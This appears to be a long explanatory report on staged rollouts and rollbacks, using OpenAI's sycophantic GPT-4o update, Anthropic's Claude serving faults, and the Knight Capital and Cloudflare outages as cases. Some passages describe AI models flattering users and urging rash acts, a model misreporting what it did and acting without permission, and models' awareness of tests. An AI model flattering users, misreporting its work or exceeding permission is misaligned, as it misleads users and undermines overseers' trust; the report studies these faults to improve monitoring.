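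A shared cache, which keeps copies of recently used data for speed, can distort the comparison in the same way. If the new version fills it with data that the old one cannot use, the old version also slows down, and the new one looks better than it is. Google warns that both groups can change together and recommends using absolute measures alongside the comparison, such as a fixed limit on response time. In the database example, an alarm at 80% load would have stopped the rollout before the 50% stage ended.

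In a market, interference can make a useless product look valuable. Suppose 100 sellers share 1,000 buyers a day, and an AI tool makes a seller's adverts 20% more attractive. If ten sellers get the tool, they average 11.8 sales each and the others 9.8, so the comparison shows a gain of 20%. Once all 100 have it, each is back to ten sales, because the tool only moves buyers from one seller to another.

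Rerouting one flight can affect others, so comparing flights with and without reroutes from the FAA's SMART tool can mislead in either direction. The comparison overstates the benefit if a rerouted flight takes space that another would have used. It understates the benefit if the reroute relieves a crowded sector, so that other flights arrive sooner too.

One remedy is to randomise whole groups that share resources, such as data centres with their own caches or cities with their own buyers and sellers. The operator then has far fewer independent units, perhaps 20 cities instead of two million users, so the test must run longer or the effect must be larger to be detected. Another remedy is to switch the whole service between versions every few hours, in random order. This works if the effects of one period fade before the next begins. Because a faulty version would reach everyone during its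 turn, this method is better suited to measuring a benefit than to a first safety check.

### What changes for language models

A failed web request usually returns an error code that software can count, but a language model's wrong answer normally comes with a success code, often as quickly as a right one. Error rates and response times can therefore show no problem while the answers get worse.

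Operators grade the answers, often with a second language model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat service that tests every model update on live users, typically with 10% of traffic in each group. A model estimates how often the chatbot fails to follow instructions, refuses reasonable requests or lectures the user.

Using a model to grade answers makes subtle faults harder to detect. Suppose 1% of the old version's answers and 1.2% of the new version's are bad. A grader that catches 90% of bad answers but also flags 5% of good ones would flag about 5.85% of the old version's answers and 6.02% of the new version's. Detecting that difference takes about 300,000 answers per group, seven times as many as with perfect grading. If the new version's style also causes more grading errors, a larger sample will not correct for them.

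An average can also hide new failures on cases that used to work. If a model goes from 800 right answers out of 1,000 to 830, it may have gained 80 and lost 50. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signals that could predict such losses in six model updates, such as the new model's confidence in its answers. No single signal worked across all the updates and tasks. An operator with important recurring tasks should therefore test each of them separately.

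Changes around a model can cause the same trouble. In March and April 2026, three changes made Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, worse for some users, according to the company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. The first reduced how long the model reasoned by default, and Anthropic reversed it after a month of complaints. The second was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning for the rest of the session, which made the assistant forgetful. The third was an instruction to the model to write less. It had passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop.

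The second change had passed code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A canary might have missed the bug too, because it affected only some sessions. Suppose 5% of sessions include a long break, and the bug lowers their success rate from 60% to 50%. The overall rate then falls by only half a percentage point, which takes about 150,000 sessions per group to detect. If the operator compares only sessions with a break, it needs about 385 of them per group, which it can collect from about 7,700 sessions per group. Anthropic knew which sessions the change was for, so it could have made this comparison without knowing about the bug.

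Anthropic now plans longer observation periods and gradual rollouts for any change that could make the model less capable. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) had already acknowledged that small canary groups and benchmarks could miss degraded answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends that developers first use a new prompt for 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. That is probably long enough to catch a broken output format, but it is short for a problem like the reasoning bug, which took Anthropic over a week to discover and confirm.

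Developers can also look for faults before any user sees the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a form of shadow mode that uses recorded conversations: developers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last answer and have the new model write its own. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from several versions of GPT-5, and for GPT-5.4 it registered predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release. Across the versions studied, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of roughly 15.

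*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing evaluations give little evidence about how often a fault will occur in use. Its method, which simulates deployment before release, predicted large changes better than OpenAI's usual tests, but it is too coarse to detect a rise from 1% to 1.2%. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also covers only one answer at a time, so it cannot show how users will adapt to the new model over a long conversation. However, models seldom recognise the simulated conversations as tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

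A company that rents a model from a supplier may have no control group. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that suppliers can change a hosted model without announcing a new version. The customer then cannot send half its traffic to the old version or roll back to it automatically. The paper proposes that customers write down how the model must behave, test the riskiest areas separately and block updates that fail. Blocking works only if the supplier keeps the old version available or the customer has another model ready.

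Customers can at least detect that a model has changed. A language model produces text in small units called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and checks whether the average logarithm of these probabilities has shifted. The test can detect a single step of extra training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. However, it does not show whether the answers got better or worse, and it works only if the supplier discloses the probabilities.

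*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares the models' behaviour directly, such as how toxic their answers are. It uses a sequential test, like Netflix's, with a tolerance for changes too small to matter. In the paper's case studies, the test needed only hundreds of prompts to detect changes. A customer could save the old model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and run the test every night to compare them with new answers to the same prompts.

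The saved answers work as a control group only while the prompts still resemble what users ask. Live comparisons have a related problem, because users' questions can change during the test. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that researchers have done little formal research on canary releases under these conditions. Random assignment still exposes both versions to the same change, but a model retrained to keep up may have learned from the data that caused the problem. The paper therefore treats the length of the comparison and the margin for rollback as settings to test by experiment, instead of using customary values.

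## Two chatbot services whose checks missed the fault

A trial on live users can reveal a fault only if the operator measures something that the fault makes worse. In April 2025, OpenAI tested a ChatGPT update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it, and then released it to everyone. The updated model flattered people and encouraged rash decisions. That August, faults in Anthropic's servers began to degrade some answers from its chatbot, Claude, and the company took about a month to find the causes.

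### The update that flattered users

ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI updated every few months. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), for each update engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. Part of the training is reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

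The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The new model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

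The update had gone through four kinds of check:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
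| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these included a test for flattery. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company also had tests for deception and hallucinations (made-up facts), but used them mostly to track progress, not to block a release.

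OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to trust the favorable numbers or a few experts' impressions. It trusted the numbers, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

The decision was harder at the time than it looks now. The testers were worried about the model's tone and style, and none of them had named flattery. OpenAI has not said how often such unease had proved justified before. If testers feel uneasy about half of all good updates, letting any one tester stop a release would block many good updates. But OpenAI could have held the update for a few days, collected the conversations that felt off, and worked out what they had in common.

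### Why approval was a poor measure

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy, as this fault is usually called, as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. A measure of approval is therefore likely to improve as the fault gets worse. A Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026 supports this. According to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*, 11 AI models sided with people about personal dilemmas 49% more often than humans did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

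An invented example shows how this affects a trial. Suppose users bring an unwise plan to one conversation in 20. They approve of 40% of honest answers to such plans and 80% of flattering ones. In all other conversations, they approve of 70% of answers from either version. Overall approval is then 68.5% for the honest version and 70.5% for the flattering one. Detecting that difference takes about 8,300 ratings per version by the formula in the previous section, and ChatGPT could collect them very quickly. A larger trial would only make the operator more confident in the wrong conclusion that the flattering version is better.

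Now suppose reviewers read the conversations about unwise plans and count how often the model endorses the plan. If the old version does so 20% of the time and the new one 60%, about 25 of these conversations from each version would usually reveal the difference. The reviewers would find 25 among 500 ordinary conversations. This measure needs far less data because it counts the fault directly.

Approval was even less reliable in this trial because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then used such ratings to judge it. The trial was therefore not an independent test. The SickKids researchers avoided a similar problem by running a second silent trial on new patients after repairing their model. Users also give ratings within seconds, but someone who stops taking a medicine may suffer for it weeks later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had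 focused too much on short-term feedback.

Patterns of use have the same weakness, since people may talk longer to a chatbot that agrees with them. These patterns also have commercial value. Arizona's attorney general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had concealed features that make ChatGPT flatter people to keep them on the service, according to Tom's Guide. The allegation is unproven.

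An operator can check a measure before relying on it by instructing a model to flatter users, putting that model through the same trial as a real update, and seeing whether the results get worse. If approval rises instead, the operator needs another measure for this fault. The trial should use paid testers who know that some versions may be faulty, because the public should not receive deliberately bad advice.

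### The rollback

OpenAI started the full rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched the results for two days and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation), which quickly reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

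The two steps worked well together. Changing the instructions is fast but leaves the training in place, and the slower return to the old model undoes it. Neither step could withdraw advice that people had already received.

The two days of close monitoring would have been more useful before the full release. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so if OpenAI had paused the rollout at 5% for the weekend, the model would have reached at most about 25 million of them. OpenAI might not have noticed the fault by Sunday, since the earlier trial had raised no alarm and fewer users would have been sharing odd answers online. But if even a tiny fraction of those 25 million people had complained, staff would have had complaints to review.

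A rollback also restores any faults the old version had. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o completely. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that people have filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from that model, and that OpenAI says GPT-5 reduced flattery by more than two-thirds. The reported cases involve long conversations and do not prove that GPT-4o caused the harm. Still, they are another reason to use absolute measures alongside the comparison, since both versions may flatter people equally.

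### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery to its release process. It would also treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence for them was qualitative and the trial with users looked good. In some cases it would add an opt-in "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback before launch.

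The company also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and user trials, and check more thoroughly whether models follow its published rules of behaviour. It said it would announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Users who noticed a change in the model's manner could not tell whether it was deliberate.

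### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip and also offers it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Three faults overlapped in August 2025, and Anthropic traced them in its post-mortem of 17 September.

The first was a routing error. On 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers Anthropic had set up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. Ordinary, shorter requests got worse answers there. The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the way the service divides work among its servers, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

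Routing was also "sticky": a user's follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first one. One person could therefore get poor answers repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Amazon's service, the share of misrouted requests never rose above 0.18%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by the 16th.

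On 25 August, Anthropic also misconfigured some servers that use Google's AI chips (TPUs). A feature meant to speed up the model occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault was in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. Claude picks each token at random from the most probable ones. The chips did some of the probability calculations with 16-bit numbers and others with 32-bit numbers, so two calculations could give different results for which token was most likely. Sometimes the most likely token was left out of the selection. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024.

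In late August (the post-mortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic deployed new code that fixed the disagreement and removed the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding another bug, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only when the chips processed requests in batches of certain sizes with certain model settings. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It withdrew the code from Haiku on 4 September and later switched to an exact calculation, which was slightly slower.

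Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a bad fix can make a system worse applies here, even though this fix was correct. It caused trouble because another part of the system had come to depend on what it removed.

### Why the diagnosis took a month

Anthropic normally checks its changes with benchmarks, safety tests and performance measures. Engineers also try out the model and release changes to a small canary group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For example, it may correct a wrong line of code it has written, so the final answer passes the test even though the user gets a slower and less reliable assistant.

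Complaints began in early August, but the company could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. By then the three faults were producing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a load-balancing change that looked routine.

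Privacy rules made this harder. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not reported, so the engineers could not examine many of the answers that would have helped them reproduce the faults. The limits protect people who discuss their health or their work with Claude, and dropping them to speed up repairs would mean a serious loss of privacy.

As with the reasoning bug in Claude Code, comparing the affected group directly takes far less data than watching the overall rate. Suppose that 20% of normal answers and 30% of misrouted ones are unsatisfactory. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate rises to only 20.08%, and detecting that rise takes about 3.9 million graded answers from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16% are misrouted, about 10,000 from each period are enough. An engineer who compares the two types of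 server directly needs only about 290 graded answers from each, even when 0.8% of requests are misrouted.

Anthropic might have been able to detect the routing fault without grading any answers. Its software could have counted the short requests that arrived at servers meant for long ones, which requires no access to what people wrote. The twentyfold rise in that count would have been easy to see if someone had thought to track it.

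### Checks that continue after release

The fault in OpenAI's flattery update was fully present when the update reached the gate, but the company measured the wrong thing. Anthropic's routing fault was small when it first appeared on 5 August, and it grew on 29 August because engineers changed how another part of the service handled traffic. A stricter gate on 5 August might have caught the fault, but even a perfect result that day would not have covered the effects of the later change.

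The contrast fits Anthropic's other two faults less well. Both came from newly deployed changes that had passed the company's checks, so better checks could have helped. A search for unexpected characters is simple, and Anthropic has since added one to its deployment process. It has also developed tests that more reliably tell working versions of its software from broken ones.

After release, an operator can keep sending a fixed set of test questions through the live service, by the same routes as users' questions. The tests should run on a schedule and also after every change to the servers or the traffic, even if no one expects the change to affect the answers. Anthropic promised in September 2025 to run its quality tests continuously on the live system. It also promised tools that help engineers investigate complaints without sacrificing users' privacy.

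Continuous tests miss the same faults as the gate if they use the same measures. OpenAI could have run its offline tests on the flattering model every hour without raising an alarm. Operators therefore also need to look for patterns in complaints, as OpenAI soon had to do for its coding assistant, Codex.

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team responded when users said that the assistant had got worse. The team had seen no sign of this in its own use or its main product measures. It changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had handled it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. For conversations that users choose to report, this gives engineers the link between complaints and servers that Anthropic had lacked.

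The team found several small faults rather than one large one, including a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in under 0.25% of sessions. Tests on each type of hardware showed slightly worse results on some older machines, which OpenAI removed. The team also moved all OpenAI staff to the same setup as outside users, because the company learns little about the public version from a staff trial if staff use a different one.

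### A habit that spread across versions

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. No test had failed, a single mention in an answer was harmless, and no single release would have revealed the fault clearly.

A reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality caused this, because it tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of all mentions of goblins, so goblins came up nearly 80 times as often per response with it as without it. The habit also spread to answers without the personality. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced it, because the company had used some of the models' own answers as training examples.

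OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and picked up the habit too. Rolling back one version could not have removed the habit from the training data.

A more serious fault could spread in the same way. If an operator compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates a 20% increase in a fault's frequency each time, the fault can become about two and a half times as common after five versions (1.2^5 ≈ 2.5). Also comparing every version with the same older version would expose the trend.

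### Whether the companies kept their promises

OpenAI has blocked a release over a model's behaviour at least once. In September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", the company said (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become worse in two areas: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

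OpenAI included deception in the list of blocking concerns it drew up in 2025, so this decision is good evidence that it applies the list. The decision also followed several incidents with OpenAI's autonomous agents, which gave the company other reasons for caution. The decision is weaker evidence that experts' unease alone would now stop a model that users like, because the published reasons describe specific faults.

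A month later OpenAI released an update that was worse on another of those concerns. On 29 October 2026 it changed GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its scores also fell on health questions (from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100), harder health questions (27.2 to 22.8) and mental health situations (51.7 to 48.7).

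In OpenAI's defense, the new version still made fewer factual errors than the company's August model, and OpenAI disclosed the results, as it had promised to do for small updates. But it gave the error rates only in a chart, and its release note didn't show how much the flattery had fallen. Outsiders can therefore see the change's drawbacks more easily than its benefits.

OpenAI's tests now cover more of what it missed in 2025. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced benchmarks for mental health and emotional reliance. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on mental health, hallucinations, deception and cases that users had flagged. It is unclear whether the opt-in alpha phase became a regular stage, since neither the goblin post-mortem nor the Codex investigation mentions an alpha phase.

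Anthropic's record is also mixed. When Claude Code got worse in March and April 2026, Anthropic could confirm immediately that the servers running the model were not the cause. This suggests it had improved its checks on the part of the system that failed in 2025, although it does not say whether it used the continuous tests it had promised. The new faults, such as the bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, were in the product built around the model.

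Two unrelated internal experiments made that bug hard for staff to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most sessions. According to InfoQ (2026), many staff were also using different builds from the public. Stella Laurenzo, who was not part of Anthropic's investigation, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the assistant had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. Anthropic's post-mortem does not verify all her claims, but her audit shows that customers can detect some changes from their own records. Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the exact public build, as OpenAI had arranged for Codex six months earlier.

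## Knight Capital and Cloudflare: partial activation and changes that skip the stages

An operator can rely on a staged rollout only if it knows which version each machine is running and sends every change through the stages. In 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes because one of its eight servers still had old code. Cloudflare, which routes roughly 20% of the world's web traffic (Tech Times, *Cloudflare Outage*, 2026), releases its software in stages. But in November 2025 it sent a faulty data file for its AI bot detector to its whole network at once, and websites around the world stopped loading.

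### How Knight's old code started trading

Knight's system was conventional automated trading software, not AI, but operators update AI systems server by server in much the same way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated the loss and set out its findings in *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

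One of Knight's programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight was preparing it for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker that determined which code SMARS ran for an order.

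Power Peg had counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of SMARS and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would trade without limit if anything switched it on.

Starting on 27 July, Knight copied the new code to a few servers each day. A technician missed the eighth server. Knight did not require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed.

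| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Normal handling | Power Peg runs and does not stop |
| New | Normal handling | Correct handling under the new programme |

Of these four combinations, only a new order sent to an old server is dangerous, and it should never have occurred. Before the rollout nobody was using the flag, and after a complete rollout no server would have had Power Peg, so a flagged order could reach a server with Power Peg only while the rollout was incomplete.

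Knight could not have seen this in the early stages. It ran the new code live for several days, but the programme did not start until 1 August. Before then, the servers presumably received no flagged orders, so the live running did not exercise the function Knight was about to switch on.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. SMARS made about 4 million trades for 212 customer orders, roughly 19,000 per order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owed about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Its trading also affected prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

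### Why removing the new code made matters worse

Knight's engineers looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempt to stop it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. New code is the obvious thing to suspect after a release, so removing it would often be the right response.

But the incoming orders still carried the flag, so removing the new code made seven more servers run Power Peg. If Knight's orders were spread evenly over the servers, the share of flagged orders that reached Power Peg rose from one in eight to all of them. The SEC does not say how much of the loss came after the removal.

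Knight had rolled back the servers without stopping the flagged orders. To return safely to the old version, it had to stop those orders before removing the code. It could also have disconnected SMARS from the market. That would have interrupted its customers' trading, but the fault was costing Knight an average of $10 million a minute. Its staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

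An automatic canary comparison might have led to the same mistake. It would have quickly shown that the two versions behaved differently, but the usual response to such a difference is to return to the old version, which assumes that version is safe under current conditions. Knight's old version had been safe for years but became dangerous when the orders changed.

Knight had also missed an earlier warning. SMARS received orders for pre-market trading that morning, and from about 8:01 an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

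Knight's limits did not stop the trading either. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At the average rate of about $148 million a minute over those 45 minutes, the account would have passed its limit in about a second. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders, and its monitoring screen did not show the limit. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control such risks.

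### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network passes requests between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score how likely it is that a request came from a program rather than a person. Customers can use the scores to block bots. The model needs a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request it uses to compute the score. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to every machine so the model can keep up with new kinds of bot.

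The report by Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage through five steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database to make users' access to some underlying tables explicit. The aim was to improve security and to prevent one user's bad query from affecting others.
2. The query that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table without saying which database it meant. It had always received one set of columns. With the new permissions, it also received those of the underlying tables.
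3. The file therefore listed many features more than once and grew to at least twice its normal size.
4. The software on Cloudflare's machines reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model used about 60, so this had seemed ample, but the new file exceeded it.
5. The programmers had not provided for this error. The software crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

(Cloudflare says that the file doubled, but doubling 60 features gives only 120. The file must have grown more than threefold, or it already listed more features than the model used.)

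The fault was not in the model itself. Cloudflare was also moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the software that passes requests on. The new version returned errors, while the old one kept working but gave every visitor a score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many people as well. A test that checked only for error pages would have missed the old version's failure.

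### Why the failure came and went

Cloudflare was applying the permission change to one part of the database at a time. Every five minutes, the query ran on some part of the database and produced a bad file if that part had the new permissions, or a good file if it didn't. Either file then went to the whole network within moments.

If the engineers had updated a quarter of the database, the whole network would have failed about a quarter of the time and recovered in between, because every machine got the same file. In an ordinary canary release, a quarter of users would get errors all the time, and the rest would serve as a control group. The gradual database update protected nobody and left no healthy machines to compare with the failing ones during each failure.

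The intermittent failure also misled the engineers. Cloudflare notes that a system seldom recovers by itself from this kind of internal error, so the engineers suspected that an attack was flooding the network with traffic. An attack seemed more likely because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to fail at the same time. The failure became constant only once every part of the database was producing bad files.

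If Cloudflare had changed all the permissions at once, the network would have failed steadily soon afterwards, and the engineers might have found the cause sooner. But it would have been better to keep the change gradual and record which part of the database produced each file and with which permissions. Engineers could then have compared those records with the outages. With half the database updated, the two would match by chance for six files in a row only once in 64 times.

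The fix was a simple rollback, but the wrong diagnosis delayed it. Customers saw errors from 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but the engineers were not confident that the feature file was the trigger until 13:37. At 14:24 they stopped the system from making new files, and by 14:30 they had sent an old, good one to every machine. Most traffic then recovered, but a backlog of customers trying to log in overloaded Cloudflare's control panel for most of the next hour.

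### Code in stages, data in seconds

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a recovery plan published a month later, explains why the stages did not help. New software went first to the company's own staff and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free plan. If something went wrong, the release system could restore the old version automatically. But configuration, meaning the settings and data that control how the software behaves, went through a separate system called Quicksilver, which reached 90% of servers within seconds.

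Cloudflare had a good reason for this, because attackers change their methods quickly and a defence that takes days to reach every server is of little use against them. But the company now says it rarely needs near-instant changes.

Even a very short stage would help with a fault that causes crashes. Suppose every new feature file spent its first three minutes on 1% of the servers. Cloudflare's automated test took about three minutes to detect the problem in November, so the bad file might have been stopped at that stage, and the bot detector would have kept working with slightly older data. The stage would not catch a file that made the scores a little less accurate.

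On 5 December, before Cloudflare had finished its repairs, a second change skipped the stages. The company was gradually increasing how much of each request its firewall could examine, to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Since customers' traffic did not depend on the tool, engineers switched it off through the global configuration system, which had no stages.

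Cloudflare used a killswitch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. It had used the killswitch many times and followed its normal procedure, but had never applied it to this type of rule. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then looked for the results the rule would have produced, found none and returned an error. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. The new proxy, which had returned the errors in November, was unaffected.

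Cloudflare had staged the change that looked risky but released the harmless-looking one all at once. Anthropic's engineers made a similar misjudgment in August 2025, when a routine change to load balancing greatly worsened a routing fault. An operator that stages only the changes it worries about will miss such cases.

The killswitch was still worth having. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), a post on a blog about system failures, defends such controls because every system eventually behaves in ways its makers did not expect. The fast configuration system also helped end the outage by carrying the reversal to every server in about a minute. The operator has to test these emergency controls on every type of rule they can affect.

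CrowdStrike, a security company, had the same gap between code and data. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a file of instructions for detecting attacks that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage* (2024). CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company tested new versions of its program on its own staff, then on early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. The detection files had no such stages. The fault had been present since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the files could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted any value for the 21st, so the program never tried to read it. Four successful releases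 had increased the company's trust in these files, though none had tested the faulty part. CrowdStrike withdrew the new file after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

### Testing the versions together

Knight could have found its fault by sending one flagged order to a test server running the old code. Testing the new version alone would not have revealed it. Operators therefore need compatibility tests, in which they run old and new parts together in the combinations that can occur during the rollout.

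A system can have too many combinations of old and new parts to test. With ten parts, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, of which 1,022 are mixed. But if the operator updates the parts in a fixed order and finishes each one before starting the next, only nine mixed combinations can occur, not counting the periods when a part is partly updated. The operator can test all nine, as well as those periods. The operator should also test the same steps in reverse, since a rollback passes through mixed states too.

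A fixed order helps only if every step is complete. Each server can report a fingerprint of its installed code, a short string that changes if the code does. Knight could have compared the fingerprints of its eight servers in seconds and kept the flag off until they all matched. The SEC says even a simple check by a second person could have prevented the loss. In a large network some machines are always offline, so each one should also confirm its version before accepting traffic.

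Knight could have avoided the dangerous combination by using a new flag instead of reusing the old one. A server with the old code would then probably have ignored the flag or rejected the order. Avoiding reuse is a good general rule for any marker, database field or command that old software may still recognise.

The operator should rehearse a rollback with the kinds of input the system will receive during a real one. At Knight, a rehearsal with ordinary orders would have shown no problem, but one with flagged orders would have started Power Peg on every test server. The rollback plan also has to cover everything the release changed, including data, settings and work in progress, and specify the order in which to reverse the changes.

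Some faults will pass all these tests, so the operator also needs limits on what a system can do that apply whatever the fault is. The SEC suggests comparing the orders that leave SMARS with those that enter it. Even a very generous cap of 1,000 trades per customer order would have blocked about 95% of the trades the fault caused.

### What to do with bad input

In November 2025 Cloudflare's proxy correctly detected that the feature file was too large, but then crashed. According to Cloudflare, the software that read the file could have fallen back on valid default settings. If the bot detector still failed, the proxy could have let traffic through without it. With either safeguard, customers would probably have noticed very little.

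Engineers distinguish three responses to input that a system cannot use:

| Response | For a bad feature file | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fail stale | Keep using the last good file | Nobody notices that the file is weeks old |
| Fail open | Let visitors through without a score | Bots get in |
| Fail closed | Block requests until the file works | The website is unavailable |

For a bot detector, using an old file for a few hours is the best choice, provided the system also alerts someone. Failing open is usually better than an outage, but it gives attackers a reason to try to crash the detector. Trading software should normally fail closed, because a missed trade costs much less than a million unwanted ones. The right choice depends on the harm each failure does, so the operator has to choose separately for each function.

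### Code Orange: Fail Small in 2026

Cloudflare gave its recovery plan, "Code Orange: Fail Small", priority over all other work. It aimed to stage configuration changes as it already staged software, make systems fail safely, and give engineers quicker access to their tools in an emergency. In both outages, Cloudflare's own security systems had prevented staff from reaching the tools they needed.

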